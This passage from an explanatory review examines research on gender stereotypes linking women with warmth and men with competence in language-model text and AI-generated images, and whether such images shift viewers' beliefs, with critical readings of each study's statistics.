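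The p-value is so small mostly because there were so many letters. If half of them were for men, the published test statistics correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.27 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Alpaca. If you picked one ChatGPT letter for a man and one for a woman at random, the man's would be more agentic about 58 percent of the time. The bias is real but has a modest effect on any one letter, though it could add up over thousands of applications.

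The classifier sorted sentences into agentic and communal, so a lower score for women could mean that their letters said less about achievements or more about kindness. ChatGPT also wrote the classifier's training examples. The results for tone were less consistent. ChatGPT's letters were clearly more positive for men, but the difference in Alpaca's letters was not significant at the usual 5 percent level. For formality, only Alpaca's letters showed a significant difference.

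Some individual words contradict the contrast in the study's title between warm women and exemplary men. In ChatGPT's letters, "warm" and "emotional" were among the ten adjectives that leaned most towards women, but "kind", "generous", "humble" and "respectful" were among the ten that leaned most towards men. In Alpaca's letters, "reliable" leaned towards men, while "responsible" and "prepared" leaned towards women. The lists are weak evidence for or against the contrast, because they rank words by odds ratio, which can pick out rare words by chance. ChatGPT's list for women, for example, includes "weekly" and "unnoticed".

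Wan and colleagues also claim that the models exaggerate the bias when they invent details. They identified sentences that the biography didn't support and compared them with the full letters. For women, the invented sentences were less agentic. But for men, the researchers tested only whether the invented sentences were more agentic. The p-value was 1.00, which is what such a test gives when the invented sentences are less agentic for men too. Invented sentences may contain more pleasantries for both men and women. To show that invention widens the gap, the researchers would need to compare the change for women with the change for men.

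### Asking, choosing and counting

Researchers can test a language model by asking it to rate a group, making it choose a word for the group, or counting the traits in what it writes. Ostrow and Lopez used all three methods in August 2024 with GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2, and compared the results with their survey of 97 people.

When asked to rate the seven groups, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 put them in much the same positions as people did, with women highest for warmth and men highest for competence. Their ratings were more favourable overall than people's and fell between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. In Gemini's ratings, by contrast, groups high in warmth tended to be low in competence.

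The prompts asked how society views each group and said that the model's personal beliefs were of no interest. A model that answers "women are seen as warm" may therefore be reporting a stereotype accurately. Finding out whether the model applies the stereotype requires prompts that don't mention society's views.

Choosing a single word from a list leaves less room for a cautious answer. GPT-3.5's choices were only somewhat consistent with people's. Gemini mostly chose only warmth words or only competence words for a given group. Llama 2 refused so often that the researchers left it out. Gemini also refused about a third of the prompts in a pilot, so the researchers turned off its safety settings, and its results may therefore differ from what ordinary users saw.

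The models could also list words of their own. GPT-3.5 most often gave "compassionate", "empathetic" and "nurturing" for women, while "competent" and "assertive" were among its most frequent words for men. Llama 2's list for men included "intelligent". "Competent" and "intelligent" are some of the clearest evidence that a chatbot linked men with ability, because five of the eleven competence words in the rating task, such as "decisive" and "competitive", are closer to assertiveness than to ability.

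The stories and character descriptions matched the survey less closely. The models used more warmth words than competence words for most groups, although the groups' relative positions on competence still resembled those in the survey. The most distinctive words for women in GPT-3.5's texts included "kindness" and "compassion", but also "power". For men, they included "courage" in GPT-3.5's texts and "understanding" in Llama 2's. Each group had about 50 texts, so a word can make the list because of a single plot, as "dragon" did for men.

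A model's stated opinion can also differ from the information inside it. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three small open models write messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", and then asked the same models for their impression of the writer. When asked "What is your impression of me?", the models gave answers that matched the original traits only 48 to 57 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The models called almost everyone warm and competent. Asking about an unnamed author instead raised the match to between 60 and 81 percent.

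The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. The probes identified warmth correctly 80 to 90 percent of the time and competence 75 to 85 percent. A chatbot that calls everyone competent may therefore still distinguish between people internally. However, the study looked at writing style and did not test whether the impressions differed for women and men.

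Counting traits in text is also error-prone, especially for competence. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) reports human ratings of 1,633 pairs of a sentence and the person or group it describes. Average ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.76 for trust and 0.68 for sociability, the two parts of warmth in the paper's scheme, but at only 0.56 for competence. Given no examples, GPT-5.2 chose the correct label on a seven-point scale for 28 percent of the competence ratings, while always choosing the most common label would have been correct for 24 percent. If a program makes such errors equally often for both genders, a real competence gap will look smaller.

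These studies leave the newest chatbots largely untested. Ostrow and Lopez predicted that their results would hold for later models but did not test this, and the 2026 study used GPT-5.2 only as a labeller. The results from 2023 and 2024 can't rule out that a company has since removed the gap, or overcorrected so that its model now rates women as more competent.

### Writing with biased suggestions

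Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, tested whether a language model's word suggestions, like those on a phone keyboard, change the stereotypes in what people write. In a preregistered experiment, 414 participants wrote short stories in English. Some had no suggestions, while others could choose from up to three words at a time. For each story, the suggestions came from a model that either followed or went against stereotypes about gender and sexuality.

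Suggestions against the stereotype changed what people wrote in some scenarios. For example, more people wrote about a woman president when the keyboard suggested "she". But participants rejected these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones, and stories that broke the stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario. Baumler and Daumé treat this result as an upper limit on what correcting the model could achieve, because a real product is unlikely to make every suggestion go against the stereotype.

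The experiment also covered traits from the agency-beliefs-communion model, such as whether a man or a woman in a story was trustworthy. The effects for these traits were weaker and less consistent than for occupations. One reason may be that many stories didn't make both the character's gender and the trait clear. On average, about 70 percent of the stories made a character's gender clear, and 54 percent of those with suggestions made the trait clear. If the two were unrelated, about 38 percent of stories would make both clear.

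This suggests that biased text doesn't come only from biased models. Writers already held the stereotype and kept much of it even when every suggestion contradicted it. For traits, though, the missing information makes it hard to tell whether the stereotype was weak or just poorly measured.

### Where text and pictures agree

The letter and rating studies specify a gender and measure traits. The most similar image studies are those that request portraits of "a man" and "a woman", and their results for warmth are largely the same. Language models describe women as more caring, and image generators give them stronger smiles. Weinmann's team specified the trait and left the gender open, and found no increase in women for "warm person". None of the chatbot studies above tests the association in this direction, for example by requesting stories about "a warm person" and counting how often the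 character is "she".

If a trait is more common among women than men in a real population, Bayes' rule implies that having the trait raises the odds that a person is a woman. But a language model doesn't sample its descriptions from a real population, so it can describe women as warm without also writing warm people as women. Only testing the same model in both directions, from gender to trait and from trait to gender, would show whether it does both.

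The text and image results are also consistent on agency. ChatGPT's letters used more agentic language for men, and CLIP matched men's faces more strongly with words for power. For ability, the largest effect comes from pictures, where "competent" multiplied the odds that a picture showed a man by about 9. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 1.08 for ability words in the letters, because it is based on counts of people rather than words, and such letters praise nearly everyone's abilities.

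Language models and image generators also show similar age differences between women and men. Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) describes a study in *Nature* by Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, who had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 CVs. ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced than the men, especially in high-status jobs. American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In the generated pictures of Finnish occupations, the men likewise had more grey hair and wrinkles. An employer comparing two CVs may well treat experience as a sign of competence, though the two aren't the same.

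Language models can describe a person without indicating gender, but image generators usually have to show someone who looks like a man or a woman. Suppose a language model writes 100 short texts about "an intelligent person" and uses "he" in 12, "she" in 8 and no gendered word in the other 80. Men are the subject of 60 percent of the texts that indicate a gender, but only 12 percent of all the texts. An image generator with the same leaning would show 60 men and 40 women in 100 images. Studies of text should therefore report how many texts leave gender open, because a model that usually writes "they" can have the same percentage of men among its gendered texts as a model that always picks a gender. If a product uses a language model to rewrite prompts before generating images, the rewritten prompt may already specify a gender.

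## Do such images change what viewers believe?

People who see many pictures of male engineers and female nurses might come to expect engineers to be men and nurses to be women. Researchers have found that people answer questions about occupations slightly differently soon after looking at pictures. The evidence that pictures change less conscious associations is mixed, and very few researchers have tested whether they change beliefs about traits such as intelligence and warmth.

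### Image search

In 2015, Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked American online workers what percentage of people in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, the same people saw eight search results for each job and answered again straight afterwards. The researchers had changed the mix of women and men in the results. The paper doesn't say how many people took part, but its statistics imply at least 200 estimates. With all figures in percent, the average answer followed this formula:

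new estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × old estimate + 0.07 × share of women in the pictures

Someone who first estimated that women held 30 percent of the positions in a job would be expected to say 31.5 percent after seeing eight men and 38.5 percent after seeing eight women. That gap of 7 points could plausibly be anything from 2 to 12, and it comes from the most extreme contrast possible. In Google's actual results, about 45 percent of the people pictured for a job held equally by women and men were women. By the same formula, that five-point shortfall would lower a viewer's estimate by about a third of a point. Kay and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure could have a larger effect, but they tested only a single exposure.

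In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) measured gender associations for 2,986 social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbour", in Google Images and in text from Google News. The associations were stronger in the images, both for categories that leaned female and for those that leaned male. Men also predominated in more categories in the images (62 percent) than in the text (56 percent).

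In a preregistered experiment with 423 Americans, one group searched Google Images for 22 occupations and uploaded a picture of each. A second group searched Google News for the same occupations and uploaded descriptions, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. After each upload, participants rated an occupation on a slider from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

Ratings in the image group were on average 0.06 further from neutral than in the text or control group, equivalent to 3 points on a slider from 0 to 100. The text group hardly differed from the control group. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which scored −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

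One reason is that text often didn't indicate gender. But even when both kinds of upload indicated a gender, ratings were stronger after pictures (0.41) than after text (0.35). Participants gave each rating just after choosing a picture, so some may simply have reported what they had seen.

Participants also took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group. The difference of 0.05 between the image and text groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. In *Online Images Speak Louder Than Words When It Comes to Gender Stereotypes* (Reese, 2024), Guilbeault says the effect is "not a flash in the pan". Guilbeault's paper more cautiously calls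 the implicit results suggestive, because these scores varied more between the team's studies than the slider ratings did.

### Generated images

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 percent of the results showed White men. In each of 100 trials, 100 participants saw six real faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. One group then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group viewed abstract patterns. Both groups then repeated the task.

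| Share of choices | Before generated pictures | After generated pictures | Before patterns | After patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| All men | 53.7% | 58.4% | 49.2% | 47.8% |

The generated pictures made people more likely to choose White men, and this change differed significantly from the control group's (Cohen's d = 0.46). Based on the published percentages, the share of men chosen rose by about 6 points relative to the control group. The increase was entirely in the share of White men, while the share of Black men fell slightly, so participants learned a combination of race and gender. Glickman and Sharot replicated the result in a follow-up but did not test how long it lasts.

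The research most closely related to the stereotype of competent men and warm women is *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025). Across three studies, 1,881 American participants tried what they thought was a new image generator. They chose prompts from a list and saw four pictures for each of 12 occupations, six stereotypically male and six stereotypically female. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, but the researchers controlled how many showed women.

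Participants then took an implicit association test with words for brilliance, such as "genius" and "smart", and words for friendliness, such as "kindly" and "outgoing". A positive score means someone was faster at pairing men with brilliance and women with friendliness. The table gives average scores.

| What participants saw | Study 1 (833 people) | Study 2 (523 people) | Study 3 (525 people) |
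|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects, such as books | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
| Four people per job, all matching the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three matching, one chosen at random | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Four people per job, none matching | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen the association. In Study 1, people who saw them scored slightly lower than people who saw only objects, but the differences were not significant. The study could have missed a small effect, since the results for the fully stereotyped pictures are compatible with an increase of up to 0.16 standard deviations. Sim and colleagues suggest that a few dozen pictures add little to a stereotype people already hold. Balanced pictures made no significant difference either.

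Pictures that contradicted the stereotype lowered the score in Study 1 (d = 0.29). In Study 2, people who saw them scored lower than people who saw no pictures (d = 0.21, p = 0.049), but not significantly lower than people who saw objects. In Study 3 the effect disappeared. Pooling the three comparisons with the objects group gives a d of about 0.11 (95 percent range roughly −0.01 to 0.23), so the true effect could be zero. Sim and colleagues note that Study 3 took place in February 2025, soon after the presidential inauguration, when news about diversity programmes may have left people tired of the subject. They could not test this, and chance could explain much of the difference between the studies.

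The test measures brilliance relative to friendliness, so a change in the score could also come from either half of the stereotype. Sim and colleagues cite earlier research in which the association between men and brilliance persisted when other traits replaced friendliness, which suggests that the competence half matters more. Participants in Study 1 also said directly whether they associated genius and friendliness with men or women, and the pictures had no detectable effect on either answer.

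In a preregistered experiment in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024), varied sets of generated faces reduced participants' racial and gender biases, and less varied sets increased them. This conflicts with Sim's null result for stereotyped pictures, possibly because the experiments measured different things. Kay, Guilbeault, and Glickman and Sharot all found shifts when they asked about the occupations shown in the pictures. Sim's test required people to carry an association over from pictures of physicists and nurses to the words "genius" and "friendly".

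### Which pictures do people choose?

Even if an image generator doesn't change what people believe, it can affect which pictures they use. In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and the design tool Canva, and found more stereotyped pictures than other kinds. In five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults, people were more likely to pick a stereotyped picture when the set contained more of them. The researchers attribute these choices to which pictures were available as well as to people's existing biases.

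The mix of pictures on offer can by itself have a large effect on which one people choose. If three out of four show a man, someone who picks at random will choose a man 75 percent of the time. Kay and colleagues removed that effect by balancing the gender mix across their sets of results. They asked participants to pick one of eight pictures for a business presentation. After adjusting for how professional or competent the people looked, a picture of someone whose gender made up 90 percent of the occupation had roughly twice the odds of being chosen as a picture of someone whose gender made up 10 percent.

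Warning people helps only sometimes. Gao and colleagues found that participants who knew about the stereotypes avoided those they considered harmful but kept choosing those they considered harmless. People could easily consider a smiling woman for "a warm person" harmless, because the stereotype is flattering.

In Sim's third study, 44 percent of participants said they wanted generators to match the real numbers of women and men in each occupation, and 32 percent wanted equal numbers. Only 4 percent preferred pictures that go against the stereotype, and 1 percent wanted exaggerated differences. Generators can't match real numbers for traits such as warmth and competence, because no such statistics exist.

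### Who notices the bias?

One experiment did use trait prompts, but it tested whether people notice bias, not whether their beliefs change. Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, showed grids of nine Google pictures to 280 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants guessed what the pictures had in common. The researchers then revealed the search words and asked participants to rate how objective the results were from 1 to 7. They counted ratings of 4 or lower as "not objective".

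| Search | Who the pictures mostly showed | Rated not objective |
|---|---|---|
| "Smart person" | men | 25% |
| "Warm person" | women | 33% |
| "Aggressive person" | men | 21% |
| "Anxious person" | women | 21% |
| "Hot air balloon" | – | 10% |

Most people accepted the results as objective, even when nearly everyone in them had the same gender. The share who called the results subjective may overstate how many noticed the gender skew. A participant could call the results for "smart person" subjective because a photo can't show intelligence, and a tenth of participants called even the results for balloons subjective.

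Participants also filled in a questionnaire measuring hostile sexism, which is antipathy towards women, and benevolent sexism, which is a favourable but traditional view of them. People with more benevolent sexism were less likely to question the results for "smart" and "warm". Each extra unit on the scale was associated with about 54 percent lower odds of questioning the results for "smart" and 40 percent lower odds for "warm", after adjusting for country, age, gender and experience. Hostile sexism did not significantly predict answers for any search, and benevolent sexism did not predict them for "aggressive" or "anxious". The pattern fits the idea that flattering stereotypes are harder to notice. But the researchers could not assign people to be more or less sexist, so another difference between participants might explain it.

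Labeling a picture as AI-generated doesn't reliably make people more critical of it. Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, showed 495 people pictures of either college students or older people and described them as made by AI or by humans. Participants thought the pictures of students were less biased when they believed AI had made them. For pictures of older people, the AI label did not change perceived bias, but it increased moral outrage. The experiment compared age groups, so reactions to a gender skew could differ.

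Labelling images as AI-generated may do little to change what people learn from them. AlDahoul and colleagues found no evidence that labelling faces this way changed their effect on viewers. Glickman and Sharot studied a different task, in which people judged whether groups of faces looked happy or sad. They found that people picked up more of a program's bias when they knew it was AI than when they thought it was another person. However, that program gave explicit answers, which people might trust as expert advice more than they would trust a portrait.

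### From occupations to traits

No published experiment seems to have shown people pictures generated for words such as "intelligent" or "warm" and then measured their beliefs about women and men. The research institute bidt suggests that such pictures can reinforce expectations of how men and women are or should be. The results for occupations make this plausible, but traits could work differently. People can learn from a picture that some engineers are women, but a portrait gives them no similar evidence that the person in it is intelligent.

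The closest evidence comes from text. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on first impressions with 782 people. Recommendations based on stereotyped character traits strengthened participants' existing bias, while those that contradicted the stereotype eliminated and effectively reversed that bias. The material included character descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Pictures may have a weaker effect because a portrait can only suggest what a description can state, such as that a woman is decisive.

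Pictures could also change beliefs about competence more than beliefs about warmth. Most Americans say that women and men are equally intelligent, so repeatedly seeing men in images of "intelligent people" could change many of their minds. Among those who see a difference in warmth, nearly everyone already thinks women are warmer.

For viewers, the raw share of women matters as well as the odds ratio. In the 2025 tests, adding "warm" did not increase the share of women, but two of the three generators still drew women more than four-fifths of the time. Someone who asked those two only for warm people would see mostly women, without knowing that "a person" gives the same result. Researchers could test whether this matters by showing two groups the same portraits, captioned "a warm person" for one group and "a person" for the other.

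How long any effect lasts is also unknown. Kay's participants answered immediately, and Glickman and Sharot measured choices in the same session. Guilbeault's team followed up after three days, but on implicit associations rather than the slider ratings they consider their most reliable result. A change of a few points could matter if it accumulates over years of seeing such pictures, but might hardly matter if it fades within a day.

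### The feedback-loop hypothesis

Some researchers worry that the bias could reinforce itself. Developers collect generated pictures from the web to train new generators, which could then reproduce or increase the skew. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images in circulation, so some could well end up in training data. The idea that this would strengthen the stereotype is a hypothesis.

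The growth of a stereotype from one generator to the next depends on how much each generator exaggerates its training data and how much of that data is generated. If 60 percent of the original pictures for a word show men, and every generator multiplies the odds of a man in its training data by 1.5, the first generator draws 69 percent men. If generated pictures then make up 20 percent of each later training set and the rest keeps the original mix, the share of men in generated pictures levels off at about 71 percent. If they make up 80 percent, it rises to about 87 percent. If generators only reproduce the proportions in their data, the share stays at 60 percent however many generated pictures there are.

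The evidence that generators amplify gender imbalances in their training data is inconsistent. AlDahoul and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for 10,000 pictures of "a photo of a person", and 65 percent showed men. Women and men were equally common in a sample of 88,714 pictures from its training data. But Weinmann's team got 87.5 percent women from the same model with the prompt "color portrait photograph of a person". If the direction of amplification depends on the wording of the prompt, amplification would not push every new generator the same way. Seshadri's team found that much of the apparent amplification in an earlier version disappeared once they compared prompts with similar captions.

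Glickman and Sharot's task with happy and sad faces is the best demonstration of part of the loop. Fifty people judged 53 percent of the groups of faces to be sad (the correct figure was 50 percent). A program trained on their answers said "sad" 65 percent of the time. New participants started at 50 percent, but when they saw the program's answers, they judged 56 percent of the groups to be sad on average, and 61 percent by the last round. The researchers did not train another program on these later answers, so the study covered only one turn of the loop.

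The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, its bias was also 3 points. With random labels and the same 3-point bias, its answer was "sad" every time. Captions that call someone "intelligent" have little to do with anything visible, so an image generator might exaggerate their bias in a similar way. But this program had to choose the more likely of two answers, while an image generator can draw a mixture of women and men.

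People's choices could also create a feedback loop. Users tend to pick pictures that match the stereotype and publish those. Guilbeault told Reese that image search engines adapt to what people click on and upload, making similar pictures more likely to appear in later searches. A generator trained on the web would then learn from the stereotypical pictures that users chose, even if the full set of generated pictures was balanced.
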